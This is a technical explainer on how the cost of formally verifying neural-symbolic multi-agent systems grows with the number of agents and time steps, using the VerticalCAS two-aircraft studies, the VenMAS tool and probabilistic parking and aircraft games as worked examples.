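# How the cost of formal verification grows with the number of agents when their perception is learned

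## How a multi-agent system with neural networks is verified, and where the cost comes from

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers first model the system by specifying the states it can be in and the rules by which one state leads to the next. Then they state the requirement precisely, for instance that two aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically while they are within 500 feet horizontally. A verification tool either proves that the requirement holds in every situation the model allows or produces a counterexample, which is a specific run that violates the requirement.

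Programmers have long used formal verification on safety-critical software. Researchers have since extended it to neural networks, and then to machines that depend on them, sometimes several at once. An agent is one decision-maker, such as an aircraft, a robot or a vehicle. In a common design, each agent perceives through a trained neural network, which turns the state of its surroundings into a percept such as "climb" or "obstacle ahead". Programmed rules then determine the action. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) calls this a neural-symbolic agent and presents a tool that verifies several of them together. The proof gets harder with every agent added. How much harder depends on the networks, the rules, what the agents observe and how far into the future the proof extends.

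### What a proof covers

A million simulated encounters between two aircraft can all end safely and still miss a failure, because altitudes and climb rates vary continuously and no simulation campaign tries every value. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on this point: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Searches designed to find failures also guarantee nothing if they find none, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, whereas a proof covers all executions of the model. The proof does not cover behavior outside the model, such as real pilots taking five seconds to respond when the model has them respond within one.

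Much of the work on verifying neural networks checks a network alone, which is called open-loop verification. A typical question is whether an image classifier still gives the right label after a little noise is added to the picture. Closed-loop verification checks how a system controlled by a network behaves over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the example of a car that must keep a safe distance over some period.

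The loop matters because each output changes the next input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the loop as a single function. If x is the current state, π the controller and f the physics, the next state is f(x, π(x)), and applying the same function again gives the state after that. A system is safe if no starting state in the allowed set leads to an unsafe state at any step. Checking the network alone cannot establish this, and *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, makes the same point about open-loop tools in general.

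Closed-loop proofs usually cover a limited number of time steps, called the horizon. One reason is that, according to Kouvaros (2023) in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a system of neural-symbolic agents will ever reach a bad state if the number of steps is unlimited. With a fixed horizon, the question becomes decidable but computationally demanding. Many closed-loop methods were also developed for a single agent, a restriction that *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) lists among the common limits of earlier work.

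### One neuron as a set of linear constraints

A neural network is made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function, most often the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The ReLU's graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. Everything else in a ReLU network is linear, so linear programming could solve the verification problem quickly if there were no kinks. The kinks make the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

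The usual exact treatment turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues have an example small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −2 and 2. One neuron takes their sum, s = x₁ + x₂, which lies between −4 and 4, and outputs a = max(0, s). To encode it, add a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, and require:

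- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ s
- a ≤ 4δ
- a ≤ s + 4(1 − δ)

Suppose s is 3. If δ = 0, the third line requires a ≤ 0 while the second requires a ≥ 3, which is impossible. If δ = 1, the last line requires a ≤ 3, so a must be exactly 3. Now suppose s is −1. Setting δ = 1 would require both a ≤ −1 and a ≥ 0, so δ must be 0 and a is 0. The constraints allow only the correct output. This is the big-M encoding, named after the large constants in it (here the two 4s, which come from the bounds on s). Larger constants would also be correct, but Akintunde and colleagues note that the solver often finishes sooner with tighter ones.

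The rest of the example is one more neuron, b = max(0, −s), and an output y = −a − b. To prove that y is always above −5, the solver looks for an assignment of values that satisfies every constraint and makes y equal to −5 or less. If none exists, the property holds.

Each of the two neurons can be on or off, which gives four settings. With only the first on, y equals −s, and with only the second on, y equals s. In both cases y is never below −4. The neurons can be both on or both off only when s is zero, and then y is zero. Since y does not reach −5 in any setting, the proof is complete.

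A third such neuron would make eight settings, and n of them make 2ⁿ, so ten give 1,024 and sixty give more than a billion billion. This total counts only undecided neurons, whose weighted sum could be positive or negative over the range of inputs in question. If the sum is always positive or always negative, the neuron is linear over that range and needs no switch.

In practice solvers skip most of the settings, because fixing one switch often fixes others. In the example, if the first neuron is on, s is at least zero, so the second neuron outputs zero and can be treated as off. Branch-and-bound algorithms use this by splitting on one undecided neuron at a time and dropping a branch as soon as rough bounds show that it contains no counterexample.

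The number of neurons in a network sets an upper limit on the work needed to verify it, but is a poor predictor of the actual work. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises handwritten digits. With 2,000 seconds allowed per image, the verifier left about half of the images undecided. On a network with 107,496 ReLUs, it decided every image in about two seconds. The larger network had been specially trained to be easy to verify, which lowered its accuracy to just 29%.

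### Exact methods and over-approximation

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Solving the full MILP is both sound and complete, but experimenters set a time limit, and a run that hits it (a timeout) ends without an answer.

The alternative is over-approximation, which computes a set containing everything the system can do and possibly some things it cannot. If this set is safe, so is the system. The crudest version tracks a separate interval for each neuron. In the example above, a and b each lie between 0 and 4, so y is at least −8. This bound is too loose to prove y > −5, and the result is a false alarm even though the property is true, because separate intervals don't capture that a and b can never both be 4.

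A better version keeps the big-M constraints but lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. The problem is then a linear program, which solvers handle in polynomial time. For the example, the relaxed constraints give a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2. The two right-hand sides add to 4 for any s, so y is at least −4, which completes the proof without case splits.

For larger networks, the bounds alone rarely settle the question, because slack from each layer feeds into the next. Splitting undecided neurons and recomputing the bounds on each half gradually removes the slack and makes the method complete again, but it also brings back the exponential worst case. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the same dilemma in closed-loop verification, where exact tools do not scale to large networks and tools that push sets of states forward in time lose too much precision.

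Forward methods compute a reachable set, which is all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states, one step at a time. Each step takes the previous step's over-approximate set as its input, so the errors compound over time. When agents observe one another, the errors also spread between agents, because uncertainty about one robot's position becomes uncertainty about what its neighbour's network will output.

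### Four ways in which another agent adds cost

Akintunde and colleagues define an operating cycle that shows where extra agents enter. Each agent picks an action that its rules permit, given its current percept. The agents act simultaneously, and their combined actions, called the joint action, change the physical state. Each agent's network then takes in the new state and outputs a new percept, and the cycle repeats.

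A toy example is a system of robots in a corridor. Each robot has a network of ten ReLU neurons that takes in the position and speed of every robot, including itself, and outputs "clear" or "blocked". The rules allow the robot to hold its speed or accelerate after "clear", and to brake gently or hard after "blocked", so it always has two permitted actions. The proof covers three steps. In the worst case, all ten neurons are undecided every time a network runs.

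| | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 6 |
| Inputs to each network | 4 | 6 |
| Network copies over three steps | 6 | 9 |
| Settings of the ReLU switches, at most | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁹⁰ |
| Joint actions in one step | 4 | 8 |
| Sequences of joint actions over three steps | 64 | 512 |

**State variables.** Some methods divide the state space into a grid. With 100 cells per variable, adding a third robot with two state variables increases the grid from 100 million cells to a trillion. Because of this growth, combining the agents' states into one system is generally intractable, according to Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*. Not every requirement needs the joint state. If each robot's behaviour does not depend on the others, avoiding walls can be proved separately for each of the three robots. Proving that two robots do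 not hit each other involves the states of both.

To encode several steps, a verifier unrolls the loop and writes out a separate copy of the network for each step, because the inputs change and the neurons may switch on or off differently. Each new agent adds a copy of its own network for every step. With three steps and ten switching neurons per network, one more agent adds three copies and thirty switches, which multiplies the worst-case number of on/off settings by about a billion.

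**Joint actions** also multiply as agents are added. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which concerns agents that learn by trial and error, gives the general pattern, in which N agents with 10 actions each have 10^N combinations. A proof over several steps may have to follow every sequence of combinations, and the worst-case size of Akintunde and colleagues' exact encoding is exponential in the number of agents times the number of steps. This growth depends on how many actions the rules permit at a given moment, not on how many exist. If each percept left a robot exactly one permitted action, this source of growth would disappear from the toy system.

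**Network inputs.** Extra inputs add switches indirectly, by making more neurons undecided. For example, if a neuron computes x₁ + x₂ + 5 and each input lies between −2 and 2, the sum lies between 1 and 9, so the neuron is always on. With a third input of the same range, the sum lies between −1 and 11, so the neuron could be on or off and needs a switch. This cost depends on how the network's inputs are designed. In the guarding game in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024), an agent's network takes in only that agent's own health, so it has one input however many agents play.

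Agents and time steps are partly interchangeable in this calculation. Three robots over two steps need six network copies and have 64 possible sequences of joint actions, the same as two robots over three steps. A reported number of agents is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of time steps is also given.

### From four numbers to a camera image

Learned perception ranges from networks that take in a few numbers to networks that process camera images. The aircraft networks that Akintunde and colleagues verified take in four numbers: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the two climb rates, and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. The guarding-game network is even smaller, with two hidden layers of four neurons. When a network processes camera images, each pixel is an input, and the model must also describe what the camera would show from every position.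 *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) extends closed-loop verification to this setting by putting a surrogate model of perception in the loop. Kouvaros reports that tools that check a network alone can now handle some with millions of nodes. However, most measurements of how cost grows with the number of agents concern small networks that take in a few numbers.

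## Two aircraft with neural collision-avoidance advisories

VerticalCAS is a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Once a second it issues one of nine advisories to the pilot, such as "clear of conflict", "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". A neural network chooses the advisory, and the pilot then chooses an acceleration that fits it. (The papers discussed below print the advised rates in feet per second, but 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound, so they presumably mean feet per minute.)

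In the original scenario, only one aircraft, the ownship, carries the system, and the other, the intruder, flies level. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) verified that version. Later the same year, Akintunde and colleagues gave the intruder its own VerticalCAS, so that each aircraft reacts to the other. Their study includes a formula for how the cost of the proof grows with any number of aircraft, but it reports measured times only for two.

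### The model of an encounter

Six quantities describe the encounter at any moment:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, h, between −3,000 and 3,000 ft
- the ownship's climb rate
- the intruder's climb rate
- the time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally, between 0 and 40 seconds
- the last advisory to the ownship
- the last advisory to the intruder

Both aircraft use the same nine networks, one for each advisory that an aircraft might have received a second ago. The state has to include each aircraft's last advisory because it determines which network runs next. Each network takes the first four numbers on the list as inputs and has seven hidden layers of 45 ReLU neurons, 315 in all. It outputs nine scores, and the pilot receives the advisory with the highest score. For the intruder, the model reverses the sign of h and swaps the two climb rates, so the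 inputs describe the encounter from the intruder's side.

Akintunde and colleagues call a set of neural-symbolic agents and their shared environment a neural interpreted system. The name comes from interpreted systems, a standard way of modelling several agents. Here, each agent's local state consists of its aircraft's climb rate and latest advisory (the percept). The environment's state contains the relative altitude, the climb rates and the time remaining, and changes only according to the laws of motion.

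If an aircraft already complies with its advisory, its pilot holds the climb rate. Otherwise the pilot chooses from that advisory's list of accelerations, which go up to 11.7 ft/s² in either direction. The experiments allow each pilot two choices, which makes four joint actions a second. Real pilots are not limited to a short list. In the one-aircraft version, a pilot told not to descend may use any acceleration between a quarter and a third of gravity, but the verifier samples only a few values from that range. A proof based on sampled accelerations does not cover the values in between.

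Over one second, the altitude difference changes as follows, where v is a climb rate and a an acceleration:

h′ = h − (v_own − v_int) − ½(a_own − a_int)

Suppose the intruder is 10 ft above the ownship and climbing at 5 ft/s, while the ownship descends at 5 ft/s. If neither aircraft accelerates, they are 20 ft apart a second later. If each accelerates away from the other at 9.33 ft/s², they are about 29 ft apart.

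### What the ownship can ensure

The researchers checked two properties. The first is that the ownship's pilot has a strategy that puts the aircraft more than 100 ft apart vertically after k steps, whatever the intruder's pilot does. The second is that the intruder's pilot has no strategy to prevent this separation.

If the ownship can ensure separation, the intruder cannot prevent it, but the converse can fail. To ensure separation, the ownship must commit first, to a choice that works against every choice by the intruder. For the intruder to be unable to prevent separation, the ownship only needs a good reply to each choice the intruder commits to first. Suppose each pilot can choose A or B, and the aircraft separate only if the choices differ. The intruder cannot prevent separation, because the ownship can answer A with B and B with A. But the ownship cannot ensure separation, because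 neither A nor B works against both intruder choices.

Both properties are weaker evidence of safety than they might seem. They cover only the state after exactly k seconds, not the seconds before it. They also allow the ownship's choice at each step to depend on everything that has happened so far, including the intruder's climb rate, which a pilot might not know. The encounters start 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so a five-step proof ends 20 seconds before that loss. Other researchers have since computed equilibria for the same scenario, modelling the two aircraft as players in a probabilistic game.

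### The monolithic encoding

The verification tool, VenMAS, works by trying to refute the property. Take the claim that the ownship can ensure separation after one step. Its negation is that, whichever acceleration the ownship picks, the intruder has a reply that leaves the aircraft within 100 ft of each other. VenMAS turns the negation into a mixed-integer linear program, which it can do in two ways. The monolithic encoding puts everything into a single program:

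1. Create variables for the starting state, x, and restrict them to the allowed starts.
2. Create variables for two possible next states, y₁ for the ownship's first acceleration and y₂ for its second. The program needs both, because the negation has to hold for both.
3. For y₁, write out the physics and the networks twice, once for each reply by the intruder. Add two switches that sum to 1, so that exactly one reply takes effect. Do the same for y₂.
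4. Require the altitude difference to lie between −100 and 100 ft in both y₁ and y₂.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all of this, x is a start from which the ownship cannot ensure separation. If no such values exist, the property holds for every start in the set. VenMAS covers a second step by repeating the construction from y₁ and y₂, which gives four final states; five steps give 32.

The program's size depends on the property being verified as well as on the number of agents, because this encoding adds copies for each requirement that must hold for every choice and switches for each one that must hold for at least one choice.

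### The compositional encoding

The compositional encoding keeps the switches for the ReLUs but replaces those for the pilots' choices with a separate program for each combination of choices. The one-step example has four programs, because the intruder has two possible replies to each of the ownship's two accelerations. The property fails if any program has a solution and holds otherwise. The programs are independent, so several processors can solve them in parallel, and the tool can stop at the first solution.

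The drawback is that the number of programs grows quickly with the number of steps. With two steps, the ownship has two possible first moves. Each move has two possible replies, and each reply leads to a state with four one-step programs, so there are eight possibilities per move. The programs have to cover every pairing of one move's possibilities with the other's, which makes 8² = 64. The same calculation gives 16,384 programs for three steps and more than a billion for four.

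The intruder property needs far fewer. Its negation starts with one choice by the intruder that has to work against both ownship accelerations, so the counts for one to four steps are 2, 8, 128 and 32,768. These counts follow from the encoding rules. The paper does not report them, but they fit the measured times well.

### How the program grows with the number of aircraft

Let K be the number of agents, d the number of steps and b the largest number of choices open to any agent, or to the environment, in a given state. Akintunde and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the monolithic program has size O(b^((K+1)d)) multiplied by the size of the system's description. The exponent contains K + 1 rather than K because the environment may have choices too.

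The tool encodes the negation of the property under test, so this worst case arises when the property is that *some* combination of choices leads to the outcome after d steps. The encoded formula is then that no combination does. To refute the property, the program has to contain every possible sequence of joint actions.

Ordinary safety, the property that *every* outcome is safe after d steps, is at the other extreme. Its negation requires only one unsafe outcome, so the size grows with b^(K+1) times d, which is exponential in the number of agents but only linear in the number of steps. The ownership property lies in between.

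With two choices per aircraft and a passive environment, (K+1)d in the exponent becomes Kd. The table shows how many copies of the fifth step's constraints the monolithic program contains. All entries are calculated from the encoding rules, not measured.

| Property after five steps | 2 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 10 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome is safe | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| The ownship can ensure safety | 64 | 128 | 16,384 |
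| Some outcome is safe | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ |

Each copy also gets bigger as aircraft join, because it contains the networks of all of them.

A small program can still be hard to solve. To check ordinary safety for two aircraft, the solver must choose one of four joint actions at each of five steps, which gives 1,024 possible sequences. The program no longer writes out these sequences, but the solver still has to search among them. Branch and bound may rule out most of them quickly, but the formula doesn't show whether it will.

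As with the robots in the corridor, agents with only one permitted action do not add to this growth. If only one agent has a choice, b^(K+1) falls to b.

### Worst-case complexity

The size formula describes one encoding, and another might be smaller. Complexity theory gives limits that apply to every method. Akintunde and colleagues proved that verifying neural interpreted systems against properties with a bounded number of steps is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. A problem is in coNEXPTIME if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.

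The upper bound comes from the monolithic program. Setting all the switches leaves a linear program, though its size may be exponential.

The lower bound already holds for one agent. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the one-aircraft work, proves it using quantified Boolean formulas, such as "there is a value of x₁ such that, for every value of x₂, the following is true". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the construction, each time step sets one variable to true or false, and the property alternates between "some outcome" and "every outcome" in the same order as the formula. After the last variable is set, the network computes whether the values satisfy the formula. A verifier that could handle every such system quickly could therefore decide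 every quantified Boolean formula quickly.

The known bounds for the full range of bounded properties are the same for one agent as for many, but those for safety differ. With one agent, checking safety over a bounded number of steps is coNP-complete, because a violation consists of a starting state and a path that are both short enough to check in polynomial time. Akintunde and colleagues could not show the same for an unlimited number of agents. Their bound on how many digits a violating starting state might need comes from the monolithic program, which is exponentially large when many agents have choices. If polynomially many digits always suffice, which they left open, the general problem is PSPACE-complete and bounded safety is coNP-complete.

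The gap appears to be still open in the published literature. Akintunde and colleagues restated the same two bounds in a 2023 summary of the work. Gutierrez (2026), in *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems*, proved a PSPACE-completeness result for a different model, so it does not close the gap. In that model, agents control true-or-false variables, neural components supply probabilities, and the problem is to decide whether a game with a fixed number of rounds has an equilibrium. The model has no continuous physical state, so the question of how many digits a starting state needs does not arise in the same form.

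The compositional encoding suggests an answer for ordinary safety. One sequence of joint actions is enough to show a violation, and the program for a single sequence has polynomial size however many agents there are. If that program has a solution, it has one with polynomially many digits, by the same reasoning as in the one-agent proof. This argument is a sketch based on the published definitions, not a published theorem. It does not settle the ownship property, whose program must contain many outcomes at once. Even a complete answer would not make any tool faster, since every known algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

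### Measured times for two aircraft

Akintunde and colleagues wrote VenMAS in Python and used the commercial solver Gurobi for the linear programs. They ran it on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and limited each run to one hour. In each encounter, the ownship is initially descending at 5 ft/s and the intruder climbing at 5 ft/s, and both have "clear of conflict" as their last advisory. The intruder starts 30 ft below the ownship, or 10, 50 or 90 ft above it, plus or minus 2 ft.

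The table gives the monolithic method's times, in seconds, for the ownship property.

| Steps | 30 ft below | 10 ft above | 50 ft above | 90 ft above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | timeout | timeout | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | timeout | timeout | 9.63 | 9.22 |

At three steps, moving the intruder from 10 ft to 50 ft above the ownship cuts the time by a factor of almost 1,500. The number of aircraft, the networks and the size of the program's tree of choices are the same in both columns.

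The researchers believe that from 50 and 90 ft the solver quickly establishes that the program has no solution, because the bounds on its variables are tight. For instance, if the bounds already show that the aircraft must be more than 100 ft apart, the program's requirement that they be within 100 ft cannot be met, and the solver has nothing to search. This explanation cannot hold at one step from 50 ft, where even the strongest accelerations change the gap by less than 12 ft, so the property must fail and the program must have a solution. The explanation is more plausible for longer horizons.

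The geometry also supports this explanation. An intruder that starts above the ownship is already moving away from it, and the gap widens by 10 ft every second if neither pilot accelerates. A gap that starts at 90 ft passes 100 ft almost at once. One that starts at 10 ft would be only 40 ft after three seconds, so the outcome depends on the advisories and accelerations along the way. An intruder that starts 30 ft below has to cross the ownship's altitude before it begins to move away. The researchers did not test the explanation separately, for example by deliberately loosening the bounds.

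Even from 50 ft, an easy start, the verification time grows by a factor of three to five with each step. If it only tripled after that, verifying ten steps would take about 40 minutes, and verifying the full 25 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation would take about a thousand years. This extrapolates from five points, but it shows how far a five-step result is from a proof about the whole encounter.

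The compositional method never got past three steps. From 50 ft, with the programs solved one after another, the ownship property took 42 seconds for two steps and timed out at three. The intruder property took 5.7 seconds for two steps and 214 seconds for three. By the counts above, the two-step runs involve 64 and 8 programs respectively, at about 0.7 seconds each. The three-step intruder run involves 128 programs, at about 1.7 seconds each. At that rate, the 16,384 programs in the three-step ownship run would take more than seven hours. Solving programs in parallel cut the 42 seconds to 14, but the ownship run still did not complete a third step.

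Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the compositional method did better from the two harder starts because it can stop at the first program with a solution. It was faster from 30 ft below, taking 59 seconds for three steps against 303 for the monolithic method. The results from 10 ft above are mixed, as the compositional method timed out on the three-step ownship property, which the monolithic method decided in 994 seconds.

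VenMAS is sound and complete in theory, but it computes with floating-point numbers, and its solver accepts a constraint as satisfied if the error is below one in a million. A result very close to the 100-ft limit could in principle be wrong. The researchers could not compare VenMAS with another tool because they knew of none that handled strategic properties of several neural-symbolic agents. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* has since introduced a framework for several agents with memory, but its properties are in linear temporal logic, which cannot express what one aircraft can ensure.

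### The same system with a level intruder

The one-aircraft studies seem a natural baseline for measuring how much harder verification becomes with the second aircraft. In both, the intruder starts about 130 ft below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The property is ordinary safety, meaning that after k steps the aircraft are more than 100 ft apart vertically, whatever the pilot does.

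| | One equipped aircraft, 2020 | One equipped aircraft, 2021 | Two equipped aircraft, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to each network | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Hidden neurons in each network | 100 | 100 | 315 |
| Choices per pilot | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Joint actions per step | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Property | Every outcome is safe | Every outcome is safe | What one aircraft can ensure or prevent |
| Time limit | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
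| Longest horizon tried | 6 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
| Monolithic time for three steps | 13 to 23 s | 0.12 to 0.14 s | 0.66 to 994 s |

The last row does not isolate the effect of a second aircraft, because almost everything else also differs between the columns. The two-aircraft study uses networks about three times larger and verifies a property that is harder to encode.

The two one-aircraft columns are a better comparison because they cover the same scenario before and after the tool improved. In 2020 Akintunde and colleagues tried four rates of descent, and at six steps the monolithic method hit the two-hour limit on all of them. In 2021 they solved the same four cases in under 0.2 seconds each, more than 30,000 times faster. They used a newer version of the solver and a slightly different computer, but they attributed the method's good performance to tighter bounds. For example,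 if the bounds leave only one possible advisory at a step, the program needs only one of the nine networks at that step. They did not rerun the two-aircraft scenario with the improved encoding, so some of its timeouts may come from the 2020 encoding rather than the second aircraft.

Program size explains little of this. In the 2020 one-aircraft study, the monolithic program grew steadily from 3,190 constraints at one step to 22,116 at six, while the solving time rose from 0.04 seconds to more than two hours.

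Verification time also depends on the starting state when only one aircraft is equipped. In the 2021 results, verifying ten steps took 0.26 seconds when the ownship was initially descending at 34.5 ft/s, 1,761 seconds at 40 ft/s and more than an hour at 43.5 ft/s. The researchers say the hard cases are near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts, where the bounds become looser and the solver has to split more cases.

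Which encoding is faster also depends on the bounds. With the ownship initially descending at 19.5 ft/s, the monolithic method proved safety at ten steps in half a second, while the compositional method took 170 seconds. In a second test, an agent crosses a small grid of slippery ice with holes in it. There the compositional method was faster, taking 10 seconds for eight steps while the monolithic method took 3,476. A single move on the ice can end on any of three squares. The monolithic program has to use bounds wide enough for all three, and these get looser with every step. The compositional method follows each outcome separately, so the agent's square is known exactly in each one.

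The two-aircraft study varies the number of steps and the starting altitude, but always uses two aircraft. Its times are therefore evidence of how verification time grows with the number of steps, but the growth with the number of aircraft is inferred only from the formula. VenMAS can handle more agents, and Kouvaros and colleagues later used it on their guarding game with two to six agents, though with much smaller networks.

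## Probabilistic games between two agents with neural perception

VenMAS answers yes or no, and its model has no probabilities. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model with probabilities, for which the answer is a number. The agents are players in a game who act at the same time ("concurrent"), and some of what happens next is random ("stochastic").

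The example has two cars and two parking spots in a square four units wide. A classifier maps each car's position to one of 16 cells. In each round, each car chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to park if it appears to be at a spot. If both cars are heading for the same spot and the second car looks closer to it, the first car then switches to the other spot with probability one half. The cars move half a unit, and the classifier outputs new cells.

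### Values and equilibria

In the earlier example where the aircraft separate only if one pilot chooses A and the other B, neither pilot can force the outcome. But if the ownship chooses by tossing a fair coin, the aircraft separate with probability one half whatever the intruder does. The intruder can hold the probability down to one half by doing the same. One half is the value of the game, the result each side can guarantee on average against the best possible opponent. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* how a linear program finds the value of any such one-round game.

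A game has a value in this sense only if it is zero-sum, where one player's gain is the other's loss. When the players' aims differ but do not conflict directly, researchers look for an equilibrium instead. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring it.

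Neither result is a safety proof, because both depend on the rewards. In the parking game, the first car earns 1,000 points for reaching its spot alone and loses 1,000 for crashing on the way. Each round of delay multiplies a reward or penalty by 0.6, so the penalty for a crash ten rounds away is only about 6 points. From one small area at the top edge of the square, the first car cannot avoid a crash, and the computed strategy moves it left because delaying the crash reduces the penalty. The model also counts a crash only when the classifier puts both cars in the same cell, so two cars could touch across a cell boundary without penalty.

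### Cutting the state space by percept

A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so no algorithm can compute a value for each one separately. Yan and colleagues' method groups states by percept. A ReLU network is linear for any fixed on/off setting of its neurons, so the boundaries between inputs that produce different percepts are flat. The network therefore divides the space into polyhedra (regions with flat sides), and all states in a region produce the same percepts.

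States with the same percepts can still have different futures, so the algorithm, a form of value iteration, refines the regions as it goes:

1. Start with the regions cut by the networks and the rewards, and give each the value zero.
2. For each region and joint action, find the regions that the action leads to. Cut the region wherever the destination changes.
3. Take one state from each new region and solve the one-round game there, using the previous values for whatever comes next. The result applies to the whole region.
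4. Repeat until the values barely change.

The number of regions stays finite at every iteration because rewards are constant within a region and the model restricts how the environment moves. If the motion is also piecewise linear and invertible, the regions remain polyhedra.

For example, a robot in a 4 m corridor might have a network that outputs "left" below 2 m and "right" from there on. Each round, the robot moves 1 m in either direction, or stays put if the move would take it out of the corridor. The network's outputs divide the corridor into two regions. Moving right changes the percept of a robot at 1.5 m but not of one at 0.5 m, so the algorithm cuts the first region at 1 m. It cuts the second at 3 m for the same reason. The resulting four regions need no more cuts, because each move takes all of a region into a single region.

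With a second robot, a state is a pair of positions, and each region of one robot combines with each region of the other. The network then creates 4 regions, and refinement raises the number to 16. With three robots, the number rises from 8 to 64. The number of regions grows this way even if the robots share one network and never interact. A mixed-integer solver may skip most combinations of switches, but value iteration solves a game in every region at every iteration.

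The parking experiment follows the same pattern in two dimensions. The 16 cells per car give 256 combinations for two cars. Since a car moves half a cell at a time, refinement ends with an 8 × 8 grid for each car. This gives 64² = 4,096 regions for each of the first car's two possible spots. Yan and colleagues report that this took 46 iterations and 3,825 seconds. On the same grid, a third car would raise the number of regions per spot from 4,096 to 64³ = 262,144.

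The timed run used a classifier with straight boundaries along the grid lines, not a neural network. The researchers also computed the regions for a network with one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, but gave no solving time for it. A trained network's boundaries are irregular, so shifted copies of them cross one another and leave many more small pieces. The values converge to the true ones, but the stopping rule does not guarantee that they are within the chosen tolerance when the algorithm stops.

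### Two aircraft from one starting state

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, applied the model to two aircraft that both carry VerticalCAS. They gave each pilot a level of trust in the system, from 1 to 4, which tends to rise when the pilot follows an advisory and fall otherwise. They also let each pilot choose not to accelerate, so each pilot has three choices and the two together have nine possible joint actions each second.

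Their method starts the game from one exact state and fixes the horizon, so the game can unfold in only finitely many ways. The program builds all of them as a tree and runs the networks at each state it reaches. It does not need to partition the state space or encode a network as constraints, and the networks can be of any type. But the result covers only that one start, with the intruder exactly 50 ft above the ownship. Akintunde and colleagues' proofs from 50 ft covered every altitude within 2 ft of that.

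The table shows the number of states and the time to build the model. In the last two columns, a trust level that should change stays the same with probability 0.1 for the ownship and 0.2 for the intruder.

| Horizon | States, trust certain | Build time | States, trust uncertain | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 100 | 0.06 s | 251 | 0.1 s |
| 3 s | 836 | 0.6 s | 3,174 | 4.4 s |
| 4 s | 6,997 | 36.6 s | 36,639 | 1,497 s |

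Without chance, each extra second multiplies the number of states by a little over eight, close to the number of joint actions, which is nine. A third aircraft would raise the number of joint actions to 27 and could bring the four-second tree to about 550,000 states. Even with only two aircraft, adding chance in the form of uncertain trust makes the four-second model five times larger.

Building the model takes far longer than solving it. Once the largest model was ready, the program found a Nash equilibrium in 27 seconds and a correlated one in 6. Going from three seconds to four multiplies the number of states in that case by about 12 and the build time by about 340. Running the networks once per state should take time roughly in proportion to the number of states, so much of the increase in build time probably comes from the prototype's code.

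In Yan and colleagues' worst-case formula, the tree over d steps has up to 1 + m + m² + … + m^(d−1) states at which the players still have a choice. Here m is the number of joint actions multiplied by the number of states each agent can be in, counting percepts but not the physical state. Each new agent multiplies m by its own number of actions and number of states, so the exponent contains the number of agents times the number of steps, as in Akintunde and colleagues' formula.

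The aircraft got more than 100 ft apart sooner under the equilibria than under the zero-sum strategies. This is partly because that experiment assumed both pilots wanted the largest possible gap, whereas a zero-sum intruder tries to close it. An equilibrium gives no protection against a pilot who departs from it by mistake. When the researchers added trust and fuel to the rewards, pilots ignored 20 to 25% of advisories in the four-second equilibria.

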